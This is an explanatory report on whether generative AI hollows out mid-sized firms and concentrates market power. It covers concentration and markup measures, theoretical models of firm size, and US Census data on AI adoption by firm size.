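# Does generative AI hollow out mid-sized firms and concentrate market power?

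## What a shrinking middle means, and how market power is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other work on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and business writers have argued over which firms will gain from generative AI. A common forecast is an economy shaped like a barbell, with a few very large firms, many very small ones and little in between. This is usually called hollowing out, meaning that the middle's share of sales, jobs or firms falls while the shares of small and large firms rise or hold steady. People who make this forecast often also predict that sales will concentrate in fewer firms and that the surviving firms will gain power over prices. Any one of these three predictions could come true without the others.

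### Where the claim comes from

In *The Barbell Economy Is Reshaping Your Career*, the business writer Appelo gives the popular argument that AI squeezes mid-sized firms from both sides, leaving a "barbell" of small and large ones. A three-person marketing shop with AI tools produces as much as a traditional 20-person agency, faster and for less money, while a global bank can sell tailored advice to small businesses that it used to ignore. Appelo's *Forget Downsizing Try Widesizing* says the danger is to the comfortable mid-sized company, which is too large to move quickly and too small to pay for its own infrastructure. AlgeriaTech's *The Overlooked Casualties* includes a 40-person marketing agency and a 15-year-old IT consultancy among the likely victims. In academic work, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict larger firms on average and more concentrated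 industries, because AI could give headquarters the knowledge that only local managers once had. This differs somewhat from the barbell, in which many new tiny firms would pull the average size down. Contrary to both views, an article in Fortune (2025) argues that mid-sized firms can put generative AI to use more easily than large ones because they are leaner and decide faster.

### Three different middles

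Part of the disagreement comes from the term "the middle", which can mean mid-sized firms, work of middling price or quality, or intermediaries between clients and the people who do the work.

A mid-sized firm has roughly 50 to 499 employees, though definitions vary widely. Fortune, for example, uses revenues of $50 million to $1 billion. Appelo's 20-person agency and AlgeriaTech's 40-person one are both small firms by headcount, so if three-person shops replaced them all, the change would be entirely among small firms. Headcount is also becoming a less reliable guide to how much a firm sells. UNC Kenan-Flagler, in *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, reports that generative AI is weakening the link between a start-up's growth and its hiring. If an agency of 120 people let 80 go and kept every client, it would drop out of the mid-sized class in employment data while its sales stayed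 the same.

The middle of the quality range is different from the middle of the firm-size range. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews studies of writing, customer support, software development, law and other fields, which found that AI cut the time a task takes by 15 percent to more than half. Less experienced workers gained most. This narrows the gap between the best and the weakest sellers, an effect called compression, and may well hurt those who sold work only slightly better than a beginner's. But compression is not direct evidence about firm size. A mid-priced freelancer is a firm of one, a consultancy with 5,000 staff can sell mid-priced work, and a studio of six can charge more than any of its local competitors. If clients stopped paying for average copywriting, firms of any size might lose business.

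*The Death of the Middle* also connects intermediaries (agencies, brokers, staffing firms and freelance platforms) to the barbell through transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result. It draws on a chapter by the economists Shahidi, Rusak, Manning, Fradkin and Horton, who argue that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) can do the work that creates these costs. Clients with such agents might need fewer intermediaries. But intermediaries come in every size, and in advertising they include holding companies such as WPP and Omnicom, which own many agencies each. If clients bypassed them, some of the largest firms in advertising would shrink.

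A 150-person agency that sells mid-priced campaigns and hires freelancers to do the drawing is in the middle by size, by price, and as an intermediary between clients and freelancers. This overlap is probably why people confuse the three meanings, but evidence about the agency's prices doesn't show how firms of its size are doing.

### Concentration and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Concentration is the degree to which a market's sales belong to a few firms. The simplest measure, C4, is the combined market share of the four largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms far more weight than small ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an HHI of 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000,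 and a market of countless equal firms has an HHI close to zero. The US antitrust agencies generally treat a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, an interpretation used in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Suppose one firm in a market holds a 30 percent share, five hold 10 percent each and twenty hold 1 percent each. The squared shares total 900 for the leader, 500 for the five mid-sized firms and 20 for the twenty small ones, which gives an HHI of 1,420. If the five mid-sized firms then shrink to 4 percent each, they lose 30 points of market share between them. The effect on the HHI depends on which firms gain those points.

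| | Before | Leader takes all 30 points | Thirty new firms take 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Combined share of the five in the middle | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Combined share of the smallest firms | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| C4 | 60% | 72% | 42% |
| HHI | 1,420 | 3,700 | 1,030 |
| Equal-sized firms with the same HHI | 7.0 | 2.7 | 9.7 |

Both cases are hollowing out, because the middle loses the same 30 points while the two ends gain or hold their share. The market becomes highly concentrated in one case but only just counts as moderately concentrated in the other. In an intermediate case, where the leader takes 6 of the points and twenty-four new firms take 1 percent each, the HHI is 1,420 again, so an economist who looked only at the index would see no change.

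Any such number also depends on how one defines the market and what one counts in it. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, give the example of hardware stores. Each city starts with its own local monopolist, and then two national chains expand into every city. National concentration rises sharply, even though shoppers in each city go from one store to two. National figures can also understate concentration. A single official industry code covers medicines for unrelated diseases and so hides many small monopolies. In the market for AI models, the HHI varies widely with the measure used. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of AI supply chains, puts it near 1,150 by usage on one platform that routes requests to different models, and around 490 by the number of leading models each developer released. If those releases are grouped by country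 instead, the Chinese and American shares of 48 and 41 percent alone bring the index to almost 4,000.

### Markups and market power

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above the cost of producing one more unit without losing most of its customers. Economists call that cost marginal cost, and the markup is price divided by marginal cost. A firm that charges $120 for a product with a marginal cost of $100 has a markup of 1.2. Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, calls the markup the most direct measure of market power and ties it to how readily customers leave. If raising its price by 1 percent would reduce a firm's sales by *e* percent, its most profitable markup is *e* / (*e* − 1). That markup is 1.25 for a firm that would lose 5 percent of its sales and 2 for a firm that would lose 2 percent.

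Concentration is easier to measure because it requires only sales figures, and researchers have often used it as a stand-in for market power. The Cournot model, in which firms sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to produce, justifies this. In that model, the average gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price, equals the HHI (on a scale of 0 to 1) divided by the market's sensitivity to price. With a sensitivity of 2, the leader's gains in the example above would raise the average gap from about 7 percent of the price to 18.5 percent.

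But Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, sets out another standard model in which the relationship is reversed. Sellers have different costs and offer varieties that customers can substitute for one another. When substitution gets easier, high-cost producers lose sales quickly, the lowest-cost producers gain share, and margins fall. Concentration rises because competition has become fiercer. If generative AI made rival agencies' work more alike, and clients therefore switched more freely, the model would predict a more concentrated industry with thinner margins. Syverson concludes that concentration is a result of competition and is not enough by itself to judge whether competition is strong or weak.

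Market power can also exist with very little concentration. A town may have fifty hairdressers, each with customers who would not consider going elsewhere. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, describes another way this can happen: rivals in an unconcentrated market all set prices with the same algorithm and end up charging what a monopolist would.

Even a rising markup does not prove that competition has weakened. Suppose a translation company's marginal cost falls from $100 to $50 a document because AI writes the first draft, and the company cuts its price from $120 to $75. Its markup rises from 1.2 to 1.5, but its customers pay over a third less. A high markup does not prove high profits either, because it also has to cover costs that do not vary with output. A firm that spends $1 million a year on costs that rise in step with output and another $300,000 on software and data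 needs a markup of 1.3 to break even. AI could plausibly lead many firms to spend more up front and less per job, which would raise their markups even if competition did not weaken. Researchers need separate data on prices and costs to tell these cases apart, and they rarely have it.

### How to tell AI's effect from everything else

Most studies in this field rely on two tools. The first, an AI exposure score, estimates how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically take a list of the occupation's tasks and have people or a model judge whether AI could help with each one. If it could help with 12 of 20 tasks, the score is 0.6. A firm's score is the average across its staff, so a firm with half its staff in that occupation and half in one that scores 0.1 gets 0.35. A highly exposed firm may still not use AI at all, and scores go out of date as models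 improve.

Difference-in-differences compares how more affected and less affected groups change after an event. For example, if mid-sized firms' share of sales fell from 40 to 34 percent in highly exposed industries after ChatGPT appeared, and from 40 to 38 percent in industries with little exposure, the estimated effect of AI would be a loss of four percentage points (six minus two). *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses the same method to study new firms, comparing areas with a lot of AI against other areas before and after ChatGPT. The high-AI areas gained roughly eight extra small firms a quarter, while fewer large firms started up there. These estimates divide new firms into small and large, so they cannot show what happened to mid-sized firms.

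The method is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years, but other changes were under way when ChatGPT was released. US interest rates were rising steeply and the pandemic boom in online services was fading, and both hurt software and marketing firms, which are also highly exposed to AI. Exposed firms may also win customers from unexposed ones, in which case AI has affected the comparison group too.

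### The trend before generative AI

Concentration was already rising in many industries before generative AI. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised old US tax statistics and found that the top 1 percent of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 percent in the early 1930s to 97 percent. Profitability showed no such long-run trend. Concentration rose less within industries. Shapiro and Yurukoglu cite figures by Autor and colleagues showing that the median C4 rose from about 39 to 43 percent in manufacturing and from about 11 to 14 percent in services between 1982 and 2012.

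Economists dispute whether competition weakened. Benkard, Yurukoglu and colleagues found that the median C4 across several hundred narrowly defined consumer markets fell from about 77.5 to 72.5 percent between 1994 and 2019. Both trends can be real if successful firms spread into neighbouring markets, as the hardware chains did. The Sling objects that no finding of rising concentration could count against Shapiro and Yurukoglu's way of weighing the evidence. Markup estimates don't settle the question either. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews the best-known estimate, in which the average US markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, mostly because sales shifted towards firms whose markups were already high. Miller notes that the method cannot separate higher prices from lower costs.

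A rise in concentration since 2022 is weak evidence of an effect from AI unless it is faster than the earlier trend. In services, the four-firm concentration ratio (C4) was already rising by about 0.1 percentage points a year, so a rise of 0.3 points in the three years after ChatGPT's release would only match that trend.

### What would count for and against the claim

The best evidence for hollowing out would be a fall in mid-sized firms' share of both sales and jobs that begins after 2022 and is steeper in industries more exposed to generative AI, while the smallest and largest firms keep or increase their shares. A fall in jobs alone would be weak support, because firms may be doing the same business with fewer people. If small firms lost share along with mid-sized ones, that would be ordinary concentration. A mid-sized share that held steady in the most exposed industries, or fell just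 as fast in the least exposed ones, would count against the claim.

The relevant evidence on concentration is whether C4 or the HHI rises faster than its earlier trend in markets narrow enough that customers actually choose among the sellers. Later regressions of concentration on AI use attempt a similar test with broader industries. Counts of new firms are a poor substitute, because thousands of newcomers with almost no sales barely change the HHI. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where makers present new products. They found a sharp rise in solo founders after ChatGPT's release, while teams continued to dominate the top ranks.

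Power over prices is the hardest of the three to establish. The evidence for it would be that firms use AI to cut costs, keep the savings, lose few customers as a result, and earn profits that exceed what they spent on the technology. Prices that fell roughly in line with costs would be evidence against it, even in a market with fewer sellers. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it. The distinction matters because a rising markup at a company that sells AI models is not evidence that the advertising agencies buying them have gained power over their own clients.

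## Why AI might favour very small and very large firms

AI has to help small and large firms more than mid-sized ones if the middle is to shrink while both ends hold or grow. Economists have proposed several reasons why it might, most of them from theoretical models. Each reason depends on assumptions about what AI costs and what it can do, and under different assumptions the same mechanism can favour mid-sized firms or make no difference to firm size.

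### The fixed cost of adoption

The simplest mechanism is the fixed cost of adoption, which is what a firm must spend to use AI regardless of how much it produces. In an invented example, any firm can buy off-the-shelf AI tools that save it 5 percent of revenue at no fixed cost. A custom system, connected to the firm's own records and software, saves 15 percent but costs $3 million a year. The extra 10 percent exceeds $3 million only if the firm's revenue is above $30 million. A firm with revenue of $20 million would save $3 million with the custom system and spend all of it on the system, so it keeps the off-the-shelf tools. A firm with revenue of $500 million would save $75 million with the custom system, or 14.4 percent of revenue after paying the $3 million.

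Suppose each employee brings in $200,000 a year. Mid-sized firms, with 50 to 499 employees, then have revenues of $10 million to about $100 million, and the $30 million threshold falls at 150 employees. Below that threshold, a firm of 100 people saves the same share of its revenue as a firm of ten. A fixed cost can therefore explain why large firms have an advantage, but it gives the smallest firms no advantage over mid-sized ones.

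Small firms would gain on mid-sized firms if AI also removed an older fixed cost. Suppose a firm needs lawyers, accountants and designers costing $1 million a year to win big contracts. That is 5 percent of revenue for the $20 million firm but half of revenue for a $2 million firm, so the smaller firm does without them. If AI tools do the same work for 1 percent of revenue, the larger firm saves some money, but the smaller one can now bid for contracts it could not compete for before. The popular story of a three-person shop matching a 20-person agency relies on this effect. The $20 million firm would lose its advantage over small rivals and still be unable to afford the system that its large rivals use.

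The result changes if custom systems become cheap to integrate or off-the-shelf tools become nearly as good as custom ones. The table shows each firm's saving as a share of revenue when it picks the better option.

| Annual revenue | Custom system costs $3 million | Custom system costs $300,000 | Custom costs $3 million, off-the-shelf tools save 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | 5% | 12% |
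| $20 million | 5% | 13.5% | 12% |
| $100 million | 12% | 14.7% | 12% |
| $500 million | 14.4% | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Cheap integration helps smaller mid-sized firms most. The threshold drops to $3 million of revenue, and the $20 million firm gains 8.5 points, compared with half a point for the largest firm and nothing for the smallest. Better off-the-shelf tools help both small and mid-sized firms, and only firms with more than $100 million of revenue still have a reason to build their own.

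The fixed cost is hard to estimate in practice. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that every firm has equal access to AI and that adapting it costs almost nothing. They cite an Andreessen Horowitz survey of 100 Fortune 500 companies, in which 94 percent were customising existing models and only 6 percent were building their own. Suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic bear the cost of training the models, and their customers pay mostly for use. But the survey covered only very large companies, and adapting a model is only part of the cost. Cleaning up old records, connecting them to the model and retraining staff could easily cost more.

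Whether a mid-sized firm loses business also depends on what its large rivals do with their savings. Suppose the firm makes $8 of profit on every $100 of sales, and a large rival with a custom system cuts its prices by 10 percent. If the firm matches the cut, its own 5 percent saving covers half of it and its profit falls to $3. If the rival instead keeps its prices the same and takes the savings as profit, its markup rises, but the mid-sized firm keeps its customers and its own saving.

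Large firms might also gain from the data that AI produces as it works. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a feedback loop in which agents generate training data on the job, and the firm uses the data to improve them and copies the improvement to every agent it runs. A firm with more work would improve its agents faster, and its cost per job would fall as it grew. They acknowledge that additional data brings diminishing returns in prediction tasks, such as demand forecasting, but expect agents to keep improving. The advantage would disappear if the AI supplier learned from all its customers and sold the improved agent to everyone.

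### Buying work or employing people

A firm's size also depends on how much of its work it does itself rather than buying from others. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist because using markets involves transaction costs, including the cost of making a separate contract for each job. An employer replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is most useful when the employer cannot say in advance exactly what work it will need.

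Running an organisation has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise with size. As the work grows, it becomes more varied and spread out, and managers have more to organise and make more mistakes about how to use people and money. A firm therefore grows until handling one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm.

Suppose an agency needs a steady supply of illustrations, and an illustrator's time costs $400 a drawing whether the agency employs the illustrator or not. Finding a freelancer, agreeing terms and checking the work adds $120, while managing an employee adds $80, so the agency employs someone. If AI cuts the cost of dealing with freelancers to $30, hiring a freelancer becomes cheaper. But if AI also cuts the cost of managing an employee to $20, by handling schedules, briefings and reviews, the agency goes back to employing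 someone, because that is again the lower of the two costs.

Coase made the same point about the telephone. In the main text he says it tends to enlarge firms because it lets managers control work at a distance. In a footnote he adds that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising work within a firm, and that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the first cost more than the second.

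AI could lead to smaller firms if, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?*, AI agents can handle purchasing at low cost. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once and keep checking on the supplier afterwards. A one-person business could then find clients and subcontractors without a sales team or a purchasing department. Large firms could use the same agents to buy work that their own departments now do, which would reduce their headcount.

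*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this argument to companies that sell ready-made AI products for one profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting separate components, handling errors and keeping everything running themselves cost more than the seller's premium. AI agents can now do much of the connecting. Customers should therefore pay less for the parts that an agent can easily assemble, and keep paying for the rest. A mid-sized firm that mainly puts other people's work together is exposed to the same change.

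Several things limit how far this can go. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent has to know what its user wants. This is easy when the user is selling a house and cares mostly about price and speed, but hard when the user is a buyer with dozens of preferences. Coase expected firms to keep in-house the work that a client cannot describe in advance. If everyone's agents send out hundreds of enquiries, suppliers may also struggle to find the serious ones. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that oversight rules and the cost of moving a company's official records to another system can keep work together even when the tasks are easy to separate. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible when several suppliers and their agents contribute to a piece of work, since someone still has to defend the result. A client who wants a single firm to take the blame for a bad audit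 may still prefer one with a reputation and money to lose.

Hadfield and Koh set out the opposite case, in which AI makes large organisations easier to run. People can pass on only so much of what they know, and they need supervision because most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could design them not to shirk. If these human limits are what stops firms from growing, AI could let firms grow larger. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. In the model, as AI lowers the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm, and different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

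This case depends on agents doing what their owners intend. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that developers cannot be sure what goals an agent has learned, and that copies of one agent can all make the same mistake. A company with 10,000 agents might need a large staff to check them. Its cost of organising would then rise with size, much as Coase expected for firms run by people.

Since transactions vary widely, both changes could happen at once. Simple, self-contained jobs such as logo design could move to the market, while work that depends on shared records, such as insurance claims, could move into larger organisations. This would take work from mid-sized firms that bundle simple jobs for clients. But if AI mainly made markets cheaper to use, large firms would shrink too, leaving a more fragmented economy rather than one split between very small and very large firms.

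### Workers, solvers and the size of firms

Ide and Talamàs model how firms divide routine work and hard cases among people. People have the same amount of time but differ in knowledge, *z*, the share of problems a person can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who take on each job first, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when a worker gets stuck. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*.

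If each request takes half a unit of the solver's time, one solver can support five workers who handle 60 percent of problems themselves, or ten who handle 80 percent. The firm's output is the number of workers multiplied by the share of problems the solver can solve, so five workers with a solver who can solve 90 percent produce 4.5 units, compared with 3.9 if all six people worked alone.

In the model, AI is a supply of agents that all have the same level of knowledge. These agents are "autonomous", meaning they can do the routine work as well as give advice. Their effect on firms depends on whether they know about as much as a human worker or a human solver.

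When AI knows only as much as a worker, it becomes a cheap source of routine labour. Firms want more solvers to supervise this labour, so they promote the most knowledgeable human workers. The new solvers know less than the old ones, and the remaining workers need more help, so each solver can support fewer of them. Firms become smaller and less productive.

When AI can solve the same problems as a human solver, beginners take their problems to AI. The least knowledgeable human solvers go back to routine work. They need little help with it, so each remaining solver can support a bigger team, and firms become larger and more productive.

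The table uses an example from the paper with a population of 100 million, in which knowledge is spread evenly and each request takes half a unit of time. The output figures follow from the model's formulas. Size here means output, not headcount.

| | Before AI | AI with a worker's knowledge | AI with a solver's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems AI can solve | none | 42.5% | 85% |
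| Firms with a solver and workers | 23.6 million | 46.7 million | 29.3 million |
| Output of the smallest such firm | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Output of the largest such firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

If AI improves from a worker's level to a solver's, firms should first shrink and later grow. Evidence from the period of weaker AI would then be a poor guide to later changes in firm size.

The largest firms in the last column each consist of one person supervising about 13 units of AI labour. Ide and Talamàs call them superstar firms with "scale but no mass". They are the smallest firms in the economy by headcount but the largest by output, so a barbell in employment data need not appear in sales data, or vice versa.

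The examples of reorganisation are anecdotal. In investment banks, junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks the juniors used to work on. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who work on mergers said that AI document review had freed junior lawyers to deal with clients and do legal analysis.

AI that can only advise most benefits the least knowledgeable people, because it gives them cheap help without competing with them for routine work. This fits the experiments with AI assistants, which found that the gap between less and more skilled workers narrowed. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, though total output is higher than with AI that only advises. A company could therefore see the gap among its staff narrow while AI only advises them, then widen once AI does the work itself.

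The model leaves out much of what matters for market power. Its firms have no fixed costs, all of them can rent the same AI, and competition drives their profits to zero. Each firm has at most two layers, so the model cannot represent a company with departments and middle managers. The results on size are about the smallest and largest firms, and do not show how much output the firms in between would lose or gain.

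### An empty middle in the quality range

A market can also lose its mid-quality products while firm sizes stay the same. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how a collapse in the cost of producing creative work could cause this, but it does not measure a real market.

In the model, a person's costs rise with the square of quality, so work that is twice as good costs four times as much to make. AI has a small set-up cost and a very low cost per piece, but the quality of its work is capped. Each creator chooses between using AI and working by hand, and more skilled creators produce better work by hand.

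Suppose AI can make a logo that scores 65 out of 100 for quality for $5, and such logos sell for $10. A designer whose logos score 68 spends $60 worth of time on each, and few clients will pay that much for three more points. A designer whose logos score 90 spends about $105 worth of time on each and may find clients willing to pay $150. The designer at 68 is better off switching to AI or leaving the market, so nobody sells logos just above 65. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the least skilled creators exit, the next group uses AI, and only the most skilled continue by hand.

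The prediction that one group of creators exits is the weakest part of this result. The model assumes that AI output is the same whoever uses it, so if using AI is profitable for one unskilled creator, it is profitable for all, and none should leave. A group would exit only if using AI well took some skill, or if the creators had too little money to last through the change.

In the first simulation, AI work costs 5 percent as much as human work and reaches 65 percent of its creative quality. Before AI, 14.4 percent of consumers buy something, at a price of 2.32. Afterwards, 12.8 percent buy human work at 2.00 and 35.4 percent buy AI work at 1.10. Nearly all the AI sales are additional, because most of those buyers previously found the product too expensive. The average price paid falls by about 42 percent. Human creators' revenue falls by 23 percent, much less than their shrinking share of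 the market would suggest.

A second simulation follows 50 creators over 200 periods as they learn new skills, adopt AI or go bankrupt. About 18 percent survive, and the HHI rises from 174 to 1,462. These numbers are weak evidence about real markets because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings in which some creators survived and others did not, so the survival rate partly reflects their choice.

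The gap in quality depends on the assumption that creators work either with AI or by hand, but not both. In practice, a designer could take the AI logo of quality 65, spend $15 worth of time improving it and sell a logo of quality 72. Many people already work this way, and their work would fill much of the gap. The gap also moves as AI improves. If the best AI logos rose in quality from 65 to 85, a designer who makes logos of quality 90 would face the problem that a designer who makes logos of quality 68 faces now.

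Zhang and Zhang's model also includes "information pollution". As AI content multiplies, buyers, including those looking for human work, have to search harder for what they want. If searching becomes too hard, some stop buying, and cheaper production can leave people worse off overall. Buyers tired of searching might turn to names they already know, which would help established firms, but the model doesn't include brands. It also treats creators as individuals, so it can't be used to predict how firms of 50 or 500 people would fare.

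### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their prediction of larger firms on a 1945 argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot have much of the necessary knowledge and cannot easily pass it on. The same argument applies within a company, where a café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes but headquarters doesn't.

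In their model, a headquarters and two local managers must decide who will own assets such as the cafés and their ovens. Ownership matters because the parties cannot write a contract that covers everything. A manager who owns the café keeps it if the relationship with headquarters breaks down, and so has more reason to put effort into learning local tastes. While only the manager has that knowledge, headquarters can do nothing useful with the café without the manager. Moving ownership to headquarters would weaken the manager's incentive without strengthening that of headquarters, so the manager should own the café.

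AI changes this when it turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can hold, such as sales records, transcripts of conversations or a model's predictions of demand. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and coordinate all the cafés together. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. If managers could achieve 20 percent alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60 percent. If they could achieve half, it would have to raise it by more than 150 percent. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, but the model no longer guarantees it.

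Headquarters must also be able to process the information it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to many managers and limit how many sites headquarters can handle. Take a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could achieve 20 percent alone. If headquarters can process information from only half of them, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

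Retail offers the clearest precedents. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to headquarters, where managers decided what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. This fits the theory, but the decline happened before generative AI, and cheaper imports, suburban growth and the buying power of large chains could also explain much of it.

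The mechanism can also work in reverse, because AI can put headquarters' knowledge of suppliers, pricing and how to run a shop into a form that others can use. An independent café with a good AI adviser might no longer need to join a franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make decentralisation possible where it was not before, but expect central control to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another.

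Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss other forces that keep decisions local. People still read faces and handle physical objects better than machines in many settings, and AI trained on past data does worse in rare situations. Some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can travel to a distant controller and back. Privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling its data, competition law can block mergers, and many people want a human to make certain decisions whatever the drawbacks. Local decisions may also work better in periods of rapid change, so centralisation need not rise steadily. They expect most of these limits to matter less as AI improves. Their expectation is least convincing for laws and preferences, which do not weaken just because the technology gets better.

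Central control helps firms coordinate many sites. A single shop gains nothing from it, and a regional chain of 12 shops gains something, but usually less than a national chain. Small firms could also lose their independence without failing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that "add-on" deals, in which private-equity owners buy businesses to combine with ones they already own, rose from 43 percent of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72 percent in 2020.

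### Which firms gain

Expensive custom systems and centralised knowledge mainly help large firms. They disadvantage small and mid-sized firms alike, so on their own they would concentrate the market without hollowing out the middle in particular. Good off-the-shelf tools help all firms, and they help small firms most where they replace specialists that only bigger firms could afford. Lower transaction costs between businesses make it easier for small suppliers to sell and for large companies to buy.

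A mid-sized firm is most at risk when these changes happen in the same market. A 150-person agency could lose simple jobs to freelancers whom clients' AI agents can find and check, and big accounts to a holding company that spreads the cost of a custom system over thousands of staff. If the agency's work is of average quality, cheap AI output would also put pressure on its prices. If freelancers couldn't reach its clients, or no rival were large enough to benefit from a custom system, the agency would face pressure from only one side.

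Cheaper AI integration is the change most likely to protect mid-sized firms. Many of them have enough work to benefit from a custom system but too little revenue to pay $3 million a year for one, and they would gain the most if the price fell. AI adoption rates by firm size are the first indication of how much this cost limits them.

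## Which firms adopt AI, and which new firms appear

In US Census Bureau data, firms with 50 to 249 employees use AI more often than any group of smaller firms, though less often than the largest firms. Firms with 5 to 19 employees use it least often. This is evidence against the idea that the fixed cost of adoption holds mid-sized firms back more than others, because they would then use AI less often than both smaller and larger firms.

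### AI use by firm size

The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Because single surveys are noisy, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages six consecutive surveys for each size class. The latest averages run to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
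|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The adoption rate rises with firm size from five employees upwards, but firms with fewer than five have a slightly higher rate than the next size group. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, call this curve J-shaped. The difference at the bottom is only about two percentage points, and Willison's averages come without margins of error, but it could well be real. In a firm of three, the owner who answers the survey probably knows whether anyone used a chatbot that fortnight, and an owner who does all the marketing and bookkeeping has plenty of uses for one.

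The top size class groups companies of 300 people with the largest employers in the country, so it can't show how firms at the upper end of the middle are doing. Very large firms probably raise its average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors were already using AI last winter. Across all sectors, 18 percent of firms used it between November 2025 and January 2026, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers, so the average firm using AI had a little over twice as many employees as the average firm that didn't.

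The national rate has risen since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every survey result, shows an increase from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent in the survey that ended on 1 November 2026. Longer comparisons are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it then began asking about any business function. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025 under the old question, then jumped to about 18 percent under the new one. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". The national rate fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent in the first survey with that wording and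 recovered in the next, so the change seems to have made little difference.

Larger firms also led in adopting older AI technologies. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms and found that fewer than 6 percent used any of five such technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition, while most very large firms used at least one. In the year to August 2024, firms with 250 or more employees had the highest rate of AI use and firms with one to four came second, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024). Firms with 50 to 249 employees have since moved well ahead of the smallest ones. The broader survey question may explain part of this change, since a firm of 150 people is more likely to have separate marketing, finance and personnel departments where someone might use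 AI.

The gap in AI adoption between large and small firms has probably widened during 2026. On the new survey question, the rate at large companies rose from around 30 percent in February to over 40 percent in October, although a chart that Apollo Global Management published in September 2025 had appeared to show it falling. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported in December that adoption growth had slowed among establishments with fewer than 10 employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expected to be using AI within six months. Such expectations deserve some weight, since the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that about 9 percent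 of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and actual use had reached that level by the end of June.

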